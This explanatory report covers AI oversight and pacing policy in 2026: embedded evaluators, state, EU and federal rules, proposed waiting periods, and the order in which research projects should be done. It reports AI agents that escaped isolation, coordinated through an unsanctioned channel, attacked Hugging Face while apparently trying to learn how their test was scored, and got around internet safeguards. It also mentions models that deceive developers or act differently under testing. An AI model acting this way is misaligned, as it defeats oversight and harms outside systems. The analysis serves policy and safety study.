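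Cotra, who works at METR, had argued against this kind of dependence six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra wrote that companies' statements about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, so evaluators should investigate the risk as scientists would and publish as much evidence as they can. Other developers could then copy safety methods that work, and scientists with no stake in AI profits could reach their own conclusions. Publication would also expose evaluators who are too friendly to the companies they inspect.

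Anthropic has a serious reason for redacting, because the details that let a rival copy a safety method may also help that rival build a stronger model. But this reason is also convenient for a company that would rather not share its methods. Under METR's arrangement, Anthropic decides which redactions are justified. A regulator with access to the full text could make that decision instead.

OpenAI offers its evaluators less access. Altman, its chief executive, matched Amodei's promise on 12 September, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of employee-level access. OpenAI grants the access it thinks each assessment needs, and METR's first assessment will focus on one training run. Apollo will have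 six people inside the company for four months, looking for signs that models might secretly work against their developers.

Apollo's agreement does not let OpenAI demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If an engineer said that a manager had skipped a safety test, and no record showed whether the test had been run, OpenAI could decline to confirm the engineer's account. Apollo could then disclose only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

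### How far the comparison with banks holds

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and too many ties to the industry. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. An accountant with such close ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

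Gyges wrote before METR published its November reports, which weaken the charge that METR would simply protect Anthropic. The reports don't change the point about METR's lack of authority. METR told the public that Anthropic might have crossed a warning threshold, but it couldn't order the company to do anything about it.

American bank examiners can legally demand a bank's records and order it to change what it does, and the bank can't dismiss examiners whose questions it dislikes. But they keep most of their findings confidential, so METR can tell the public things that a bank examiner could not. Ideally, an AI inspector would have both the examiners' powers and METR's freedom to publish.

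Anthropic pays its evaluator, Accenture. An evaluator may soften a report to keep a client, even if the client never asks it to. Accenture also has a conflict of interest because it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Bank supervision offers a model for such funding. The federal agency that supervises national banks gets most of its money from fees that those banks must pay by law, so a bank can't punish a critical examiner by cancelling a contract.

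Inspectors may not use the legal powers they have. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors had seen some of the problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Inspectors of AI companies could fail in the same way, particularly if a company's research moves faster than their paperwork. If a company redacts more in each report, or its inspectors learn of incidents from journalists, oversight is probably failing.

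### What the law requires

No government has yet given inspectors the full powers of bank examiners over an AI company's internal research, but several have begun to require disclosure. The main duties in the state laws below apply to large developers of the most advanced models.

| Rule | Main duties | Reach into internal use |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | The framework must cover internal use, and the company sends the state summaries of its risk assessments, normally every three months |
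| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | The state modelled its final requirements on California's |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 | Auditors can examine internal models if their remit includes them |
| The EU's AI Act | Assess and reduce the risks of the most powerful general-purpose models; report serious incidents without undue delay | Weak for a model that the company never puts on the European market |
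| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed September 2026 | Adopt internal controls, internal checks, outside audits and board oversight | Covers training as well as deployment, but only voluntarily |

California's law deals with internal use most directly. It requires a company's framework to address the danger that a model used internally will get around human oversight. Summaries of the company's risk assessments go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests, so officials can read material the company would not show its rivals. But the company writes the summaries and can propose a different reasonable schedule for sending them.

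California's definition of a critical incident also leaves gaps. It mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophes and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. A break-in with minor effects, like the one at Medicare, might not qualify, although it could reveal the same weakness in a company's controls as a disaster would.

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York has opened registration for developers and will fine them up to $1 million for a first violation. California can fine them up to the same amount for each violation. That is a small sum for a company like Anthropic, which hopes for a valuation above $2 trillion. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue, but its law is weaker on internal research because it exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market. A company that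 sells one model in Europe and keeps a better one for its own researchers might have to disclose much less about the better one.

The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits. An outside auditor has more reason than the company to look for problems. But yearly audits would be far too infrequent for a company whose research had sped up tenfold.

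### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The federal government has preferred voluntary measures. In September, Trump and AI executives signed a safety commitment called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord has four layers. Each company sets up controls to monitor its models during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

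This is a sensible structure for a company that wants to find its own mistakes. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the signatories had already adopted several of the practices. It also notes that such controls can fail, as when the OpenAI model behind a break-in at Hugging Face got around a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet. An outside auditor might have found that weakness earlier, but under the Accord the auditor would have reported it to OpenAI's board, and Hugging Face would have had no right to know.

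A company that breaks the Accord faces no penalty. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that, among the Accord's supporters, Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited Trump with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety. The Accord leaves room for later laws, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which legislators could eventually adopt.

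On 4 October Trump announced a federal Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's efforts to lead the world in AI. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that it has four leaders, including Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, but that Trump specified no powers, actions or oversight. The public account of the Force therefore mostly describes its purpose. If the Force gained the power to inspect companies, its duty to help America lead in AI could conflict with a finding that a company should slow down.

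### Proposals for better visibility

GovAI wants governments to supervise frontier companies through both embedded auditors and mandatory reporting. Using both makes sense because auditors can check the figures a company reports and use any surprising ones to decide what to investigate. GovAI also wants governments to monitor high-stakes AI experiments and be able to shut them down. It recommends giving civil society and the different branches of government the means to detect unlawful uses of AI, so that oversight doesn't depend on the executive alone.

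Fist and colleagues put more weight on public information and government expertise. They ask companies to publish information about the automation of their research, and ask Congress to legislate on risk management, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works with AI companies on testing, at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly. An agency without such expertise could receive a company's data and still depend on the company to explain it.

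The measures were chosen to be useful even if research never speeds up dramatically, and to avoid creating a regulator that politicians could misuse. GovAI's auditors would see more, but a president could use them to pressure a company that had criticised the government. Giving auditors fixed terms and sending their reports to a legislative committee as well as the executive would make this harder.

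### Protecting whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what a company has kept from its inspectors. Basu describes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed safety warnings from people inside the company months before its models began hacking outside systems.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. It also forbids companies to punish employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but its protections cover only people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a secret project has to rely on more general employment law. A broader rule would protect anyone who works on the models, including contractors, as long as they report to a body that can keep legitimate secrets.

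If AI replaces most of a company's researchers, few employees will be left to blow the whistle or be interviewed by evaluators. Evaluators would then need access to the instructions that executives give to AI agents and to records of the agents' work.

### Inspecting a secret government project

Almost none of this would help outsiders inspect a secret government laboratory. The state laws regulate private developers, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If a government rents its AI from a company, the company's evaluators might notice unusual activity, but officials could classify the contract and keep the evaluators out.

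The executive branch can keep a legislature uninformed for years. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in military spending, began asking about a huge, unexplained construction project. The Secretary of War asked him to stop, and he did. The project was part of the effort to build an atomic bomb, and Truman learned the details only after becoming president in 1945. Such secrecy would be more dangerous if it concealed an AI that could help the executive escape the legislature's control altogether.

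The most plausible inspectors are people who already have the right to see secrets. A small legislative committee with members from several parties could employ its own AI specialists, visit without notice and veto the most dangerous uses. Judges could review whether those uses were lawful. An inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within, could work on site full time. But legislators may defer to generals, judges may see only the government's side, and a president may dismiss an inspector. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires.

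Inspectors also need computers that the agency can't read. When staff of the US Senate's intelligence committee investigated the CIA's interrogation programme, they worked on a network at a CIA facility. The CIA's own inspector general found in 2014 that CIA employees had improperly gained access to the committee's part of the network. METR's staff, who use Anthropic's equipment, could face the same problem. An agency with advanced AI could also predict what inspectors would ask for next and prepare a misleading answer.

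An unelected government may have no independent legislature or court to check its use of AI. Its rivals would have to rely on spies, estimates of its computing power or an agreement between states. In a democracy, legislators should be suspicious if the agency using the AI briefs only a few leaders and forbids them to consult experts, or if it reports an important use of the AI only afterward.

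## Decide how fast to proceed

An inspector's warning that research is moving too fast is useful only if the people in charge are able and willing to slow down. Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities grow without stopping development. It gives researchers time to find the flaws in one system before they use it to build the next. But it also reduces the government's or company's lead over its rivals, and people have to wait longer for the benefits of progress.

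### The options and what they cost

In the earlier example, the holder is six months ahead and does research at ten times the old pace. The table shows how far ahead the holder would be, in months of old-pace progress, when its rival reached the holder's starting point.

| Option | Final advantage | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 60 months | A flaw in one system passes to its successors before anyone notices |
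| Two months of safety work, then full speed | 40 months | The two months go by and researchers learn little |
| A speed limit that halves the acceleration to fivefold | 30 months | Staff find research that the limit doesn't cover |
| A halt if a warning sign appears | 60 months, or less if the sign appears | The holder redefines the sign when it becomes inconvenient |
| Stopping to help a rival | None of its own | The rival turns out to be careless |

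The two-month pause reduces the advantage by a third, because the holder then has only four months left, which at ten times the normal speed yields 40 months' worth of progress instead of 60. But if AI speeds up safety research as much as other research, the pause could produce 20 months' worth of safety research. The real figure would probably be lower, because people have to check the results and can't safely leave that to the AI they are studying.

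The holder's lead shrinks during a pause only because its rival keeps working. If both stopped for two months, the lead would still be six months. A government can order every company under its jurisdiction to stop on the same day, so that none gains on the others, but a company can only ask its competitors to join it.

A conditional halt is easy to promise because it requires no sacrifice until the condition is met. If the promise can be withdrawn, it is weakest when keeping it does require sacrifice. In June 2026 Anthropic asked AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, compared the situation to driving a car that has only a gas pedal, according to Quartz (2026). But four months before making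 this request, Anthropic had dropped its own commitments to pause unilaterally.

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the best-known promise to help a rival. To avoid a final race with no time for precautions, OpenAI said it would stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The details were left to case-by-case agreements, but the charter suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

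The clause has had little visible effect. It names nobody outside OpenAI to judge whether a rival qualifies, so OpenAI can always conclude that none does. The time condition may be close to being met. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives one forecaster's median date for a superhuman AI researcher as May 2027 and the others' as later that year. Yet OpenAI is still competing with Anthropic, and it paused training in 2026 to repair its own safeguards, not to help anyone else. The clause would matter most to a holder if the company in second place honoured it, because the holder would then have much less reason to hurry.

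### What a year's delay costs in lives

About 60 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die each year. If AI could prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in 60 million deaths. Human extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people, so lowering its probability by one percentage point would save 82 million lives on average. A one-year delay would therefore break even if it lowered the probability of extinction by 60 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.7 percentage points.

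A one-year delay that cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 9% would therefore save 22 million more lives than would be lost by waiting. If it cut the chance only to 9.5%, it would save 41 million lives, while 60 million would be lost. On the same assumption, about 7 million lives would be lost during a six-week delay, so it would need to cut the chance of extinction by only about 0.08 percentage points to break even.

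Assuming that AI would prevent every death gives the highest possible estimate of the deaths caused by delay. New medicines would need to be tested and manufactured, and some people would still die in accidents or wars. If AI would prevent a tenth of the deaths, the threshold for a year's delay would fall to 0.07 percentage points. But the calculation also leaves out the illness and poverty that AI might relieve and any other catastrophe it might prevent, which would raise the threshold.

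The calculation also assumes that the whole world waits. If a rival deploys similar AI on the original date, the holder's delay causes few deaths but may not reduce the risk of extinction, and could increase it if the rival is less careful. Nobody can measure that risk to within a percentage point, so the calculation can show which beliefs would justify a delay but not whether those beliefs are correct.

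Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) analyzes this question for people alive now. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will die of something. In the simplest version of his model, people have about 40 years left without superintelligence and might have 1,400 with it, the life expectancy of someone who kept a healthy 20-year-old's annual risk of death. Building superintelligence would then raise average life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

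That figure compares building superintelligence at once with never building it. A government or company could also build it later, so Bostrom's fuller models account for how quickly waiting makes it safer. Under many assumptions, the best course is to move fast until very capable systems exist and then pause briefly before full deployment, because researchers learn most about safety from the systems they are worried about. A long pause gets harder to justify as further safety research yields less.

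In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei thought a pause made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because studying the models of that time to prevent later dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers now have something to study.

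Bostrom's 2026 paper deliberately leaves out people who haven't been born. Including them greatly strengthens the case for delay, because extinction would prevent all their lives while a delay would only postpone the benefits. If just 82 billion future people counted as much as those alive today, the reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay would fall from 0.7 to about 0.07 percentage points. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered vastly larger future populations and concluded that, for a utilitarian, reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Someone who thinks nothing is lost when a person never comes into existence can reject that conclusion and keep the threshold of 0.7.

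### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives some idea of what a pause achieves. In July, during a test of hacking skills, its agents broke into Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

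The damage was small, but Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could do far more harm. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, one could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is a competitor's forecast, but Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had experienced similar, less severe incidents.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing model development. Its post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, gave as reasons the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety.

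Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level. With suitable tools, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Crossing the threshold obliged OpenAI to add stronger safeguards, but not to abandon the model. A conditional rule can work this way, requiring protections that match each level of capability.

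In September another internal OpenAI model got around its safeguards and reached the internet, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the upgrades made in August after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

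During the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally, these would become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that the aviation and nuclear industries use to show that a system is acceptably safe. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training ran without live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A model also had to pass one review before staff could use it and another before release.

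OpenAI made these specific improvements within weeks. But the company itself chose when to stop and when it had done enough, and it was wrong the first time. A holder that repairs a safeguard should have a separate team try to defeat it before training resumes.

### Amodei's proposals

Employees had called for pacing before their chief executives did. On 28 July more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes the commentator Daniel Eth on the letter. Eth compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car, at least until someone can turn the engine off.

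Amodei adopted the letter's language in the September essay and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei proposed embedding evaluators in every frontier company, having companies in democracies agree on limits with government support, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian states. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of the essay. VandeHei and Allen (2026) pointed out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were still no new laws eleven weeks later.

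Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlined what legislation should contain. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess a model's risks when they started training it or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block both training and release. The law would also require embedded evaluators and set capability thresholds to hold back any model whose safety and security had not kept up with its capabilities. Amodei still called a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

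The most novel proposal is a waiting period. After finishing a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares this to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

Waiting to use a new model sets research back by less than the length of the wait, because research continues with the previous model. If the new model would double the pace of research, a company that waits 60 days spends them on work the new model would have finished in 30, so it loses 30 days. If the new model is only 20% faster, the company loses 10 days.

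A required wait before each new model is used in research matters more once AI runs the whole process of developing models. If each model built a better one in two weeks, a laboratory could go through 26 generations in a year. A 60-day wait after each model was finished would stretch each generation to 74 days, limiting the laboratory to about five a year.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the total effect with a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions about how fast AI will improve, but both are far below the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Most of that extra time would therefore have to come from the capability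 thresholds.

### What Anthropic has done itself

Anthropic adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. It also postponed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if its safety work was unsatisfactory in January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its systems.

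Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from capability research to safety and security and was moving over 100 more. Its safety researchers may use a new model during the 14-day waiting period, so they have better AI during that time than their colleagues who work on capabilities. This is sensible for any waiting period because it speeds up the search for flaws while slowing the work that could spread them.

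Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". Whether six weeks is substantial depends on the rival. American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over OpenAI but only a sixth of a nine-month lead over a Chinese laboratory.

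### Objections to pacing

David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate. He argued that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs of compliance but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most makers of small models would be exempt. But a new company trying to catch up with Anthropic would have to comply, so Sacks's objection has some merit in that case.

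Two other parts of the plan are hard to explain as self-interest. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress, and he does not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted rules only for its own benefit would have every reason to ask for the opposite. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports both proposals, although he considers Anthropic's own safety standards badly inadequate.

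Trump rejected a slowdown for a different reason, telling reporters in September that the United States was "leading China by a lot." But a country with a large lead can be more cautious without falling behind. The objection to slowing down is stronger when the lead is short or uncertain, or when poor security could let a rival steal the system during the pause.

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, which makes it harder for companies to slow down together. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman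 had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

Publicly endorsing the same essay looks like weak evidence of a secret deal, but signing an agreement to delay training would carry a much greater legal risk. Exempting such agreements from antitrust law would also be risky, since companies could use the talks to divide up customers or exclude newcomers. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Each company can already pause on its own, and a law that made them all wait the same amount of time would remove the need for an agreement.

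Any law that limits research has to define what it covers, and companies can look for ways around the definition. A bill introduced in California in December 2026, SB 27, would impose a waiting period and cap the share of computing power that the largest developers spend on frontier research. The cap would slow research immediately, while the waiting period would matter more after AI had automated the research. Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsoring organisations, support the bill but found several ways to evade it. Both limits cover only models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, so a company could do its research with a smaller model that better algorithms had made just as capable. It could also let a startup do the research and then use the results.

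Developers could also choose how to measure their own computing power. The cap would start in April 2027, but independent checks of their figures would not begin until October 2028. Legislators could remove the exemption for smaller models and start the checks on the same day as the cap. They would still have to update the definitions as the technology changed.

OpenAI's proposed limits are even harder to enforce. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed "evolving limits" on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards required before each new threshold. It suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In a piece with the same title, Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since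 requiring proof of safeguards would be a real constraint if someone independent judged the proof. But an evolving limit could rise each time a company approached it, and how well a model predicts text is only loosely related to how dangerous it is.

### The charge that pacing is too weak

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The driver ought to stop, but Amodei's offer to wait 14 days per generation of models is like slowing to 85. Even if Anthropic needed six more generations to reach the point of no return, and made no progress during the waits, they would delay it by only 84 days.

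Häggström supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), the view that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. On 18 November, others made a related complaint in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety. They called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster.

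The statement is right that Anthropic's conduct conflicts with its warnings, and Amodei openly acknowledges this. Whether Anthropic should stop depends largely on what others would do. Stopping might gain the world only a few weeks if OpenAI and Google continued, but it might gain years if seeing a leading company give up its position persuaded governments to act. No frontier company has tried this, so there is no good evidence either way.

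A holder with a clear lead has a weaker excuse than Anthropic. Its rivals can't overtake it as long as the pause is shorter than its lead and nobody steals its technology. Its investors may also be more patient than it fears. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its delay, although one day's trading is weak evidence of how shareholders would react to a year-long pause.

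### When to slow down and when to resume

The holder should write down its reasons for stopping before it needs them, because afterwards every delay will have a visible price. The following evidence would justify slowing down:

- A model escapes its isolation, tampers with its monitors or hides what it did. A second escape after a repair is worse than the first, because it casts doubt on the holder's understanding of the problem.
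- New models arrive before testers have finished with the previous ones.
- Researchers can no longer tell how a model reached an important result, or the model behaves better when it appears to know that it is being tested.
- The acceleration rises sharply and nobody can explain why.

If a problem affects only one system, the government or company can stop using that system and continue other work. If the problem comes from the training method or the laboratory's security, every model built the same way could have it, so training should stop.

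Before resuming, the holder should state the cause, show what it changed and report that people tried to defeat the new safeguard and failed. It should also look for related weaknesses, since a model that can't use one route to the internet may find another. A rival's new product may be a reason to resume if the rival is so careless that falling behind would be more dangerous than continuing. But it doesn't show that the holder's own system has become safer, so the holder should say openly that it is accepting more risk.

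The team whose work has stopped shouldn't decide alone whether to resume training. In a company, outside directors could decide after hearing from the embedded evaluators. In a government, a body independent of the agency that runs the AI could decide. Whoever decides should set a date to review the pause, but training should not restart automatically on that date. If a pause keeps being extended while nobody can name a question that researchers are using the time to answer, it is probably doing more harm than good.

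## Choose what to research first and what to withhold

A speed limit affects how much research the holder does, but somebody still has to decide what to study. Even a government or company with thousands of AIs doing research has a limited number of chips. If it uses them to simulate fusion reactors this month, it can't also use them to design vaccines.

The order in which research projects are done can matter more than how much research is done in total. Suppose a laboratory plans to build an AI tool that designs viruses and a network that detects new viruses in sewage, and each takes six months. It will have both after a year, whichever it builds first. But if it builds the design tool first and a thief copies it, the world may go six months without a way to spot an attack early. The Institute for Progress (IFP) makes this argument about AI in general, because the same abilities often help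 both attackers and defenders.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that building a very capable AI and letting it decide what else to research or withhold won't always work, because some dangers, such as new weapons of mass destruction, could arrive before people have an AI they can trust to manage them.

### Differential technology development

Differential technology development means advancing protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against. The idea has old precedents. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes how the Mohists, a school of thinkers in ancient China, spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make attacking cities impractical.

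Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gave the modern idea its original name, "differential technological development". Bostrom argued that governments probably can't prevent the development of a very profitable technology, and that a single breach might make a ban on a self-replicating weapon useless. But governments can influence how quickly technologies arrive and in what order. In biology, Bostrom wanted to speed up vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible. EA Forum's *Differential progress* explains that this approach was an alternative to slowing all technology.

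The approach works better the faster people can put a defence in place. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, so IFP thinks speeding up defence may be enough in cybersecurity. But a new virus could spread faster than factories can make vaccines, so in some areas of biology IFP also wants to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, for example by having companies that make DNA to order screen their customers and the sequences they request.

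Faster research doesn't remove this difference. Suppose an attack and its defence each take ten months to design, and the defence takes another eight months to manufacture and install. The attack is ready eight months before the defence. If AI makes the design work ten times as fast, the attack takes one month and the defence takes nine, so the gap is still eight months. To close it, the holder would have to start on the defence eight months earlier.

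### A worked ranking

A holder could compare projects by asking how much good each would do, how dangerous it would be if someone copied it, how long a defence would take, and whether others would soon make the same discovery anyway. The table gives one possible ranking, based on rough judgements. A real holder would need to judge specific projects.

| Rank | Project | Benefit | Danger if copied | Time until a defence exists | Would others soon find it? |
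|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI safety | Makes the rest of the research safer | Low, though some methods also help build stronger AI | It is itself a defence | Partly, but few researchers work on it |
| 2 | Software repair | Protects hospitals, banks and power grids | High until users install the repair | Days to months | Yes, probably within months |
| 3 | Disease detection | Early warning of natural and deliberate outbreaks | Low | It is itself a defence | Slowly, because it earns little |
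| 4 | Vaccines | Could save millions of lives | Moderate, because some virus research helps attackers | Months to years | Yes if profitable, otherwise often not |
| 5 | Cheap energy | Very large over decades | Low for solar, higher for some nuclear technology | Years for nuclear misuse | Yes, many groups are trying |
| 6 | Surveillance | Can expose attackers | High, because rulers can use it on opponents | Years, if courts and legislators act at all | Yes |
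| 7 | New weapons | May deter an enemy | Very high | Years, or never | It varies |

AI safety comes first because the holder relies on AI for all its other projects. Cheap energy ranks below vaccines partly because more people are already working on it, so the holder would add less. Someone who cares most about poverty or climate change could reasonably rank energy higher. A government that fears an attack might rank some weapons research higher, but it could start with countermeasures.

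Surveillance is the most contentious entry. Bostrom's 2002 paper found a strong initial case for developing it as vigorously as possible, because it would help governments enforce rules against dangerous technologies. But it would also help a leader track every political opponent, so a government should probably set legal limits on surveillance before developing it.

The last column can justify looking for something dangerous. Suppose hospital software has a flaw that a criminal will find in six months, and a repair takes nine months to write and install. If nobody looks for the flaw before then, hospitals will be exposed for nine months. If the holder finds it today and starts the repair, they will be exposed for only three. Even if a thief steals the finding after one month, they will be exposed for eight months, still less than nine, although the exposure will start sooner. But looking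 for a new kind of weapon that no one could defend against, and that nobody else would find for 20 years, would bring the danger forward by decades.

### Objections to ranking research this way

Most research has both good and bad uses, and people can't always tell beforehand which will matter more. Bostrom describes Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice and accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. Scientists suspect that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier to people, yet the researchers quickly published their work. A committee that looked only at proposals would probably have approved the project as pest control. The holder should therefore review surprising results as well as proposals.

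Profit and military advantage also influence which research gets done first. IFP points out that companies have little reason to study treatments they can't patent or to repeat other scientists' experiments. It cites a list of achievable medical technologies, including malaria vaccines and tuberculosis vaccines for adults, that together could save about 3.6 million lives a year. Most of the people they would save can't pay much. Generals may want a new weapon developed before the defence against it. A company could reserve a fixed share of its chips for projects that an outside committee chooses, and a legislature could do the same through the government's budget. The reserve isn't working if managers keep borrowing those chips for products or military work.

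IFP criticises Bostrom's original idea for focusing on risks and neglecting the benefits of faster progress. This is only partly fair, because his definition included speeding up beneficial technologies generally, "especially" those that reduce other dangers. But a government or company that ranked projects by safety alone could easily neglect tuberculosis, which already kills more than a million people a year.

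The holder may also misjudge what is coming. IFP notes that in 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann foresaw the danger of climate change but also expected cheap nuclear energy to become widespread. The chips that now train AI owe their design largely to video games, which no committee would have funded as AI research. The holder should therefore leave some computing power for projects that don't rank high on any list.

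Self-interest is harder to correct. Bostrom saw an advantage in "countries we identify as responsible" doing research that helps attack and defence equally, because it increases their lead over potential enemies. But nearly every government identifies itself as responsible. One test is whether the holder would accept the same ranking from a rival. A government fails this test if it calls its own missile "defensive" and an identical foreign one a threat.

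### A procedure for dangerous discoveries

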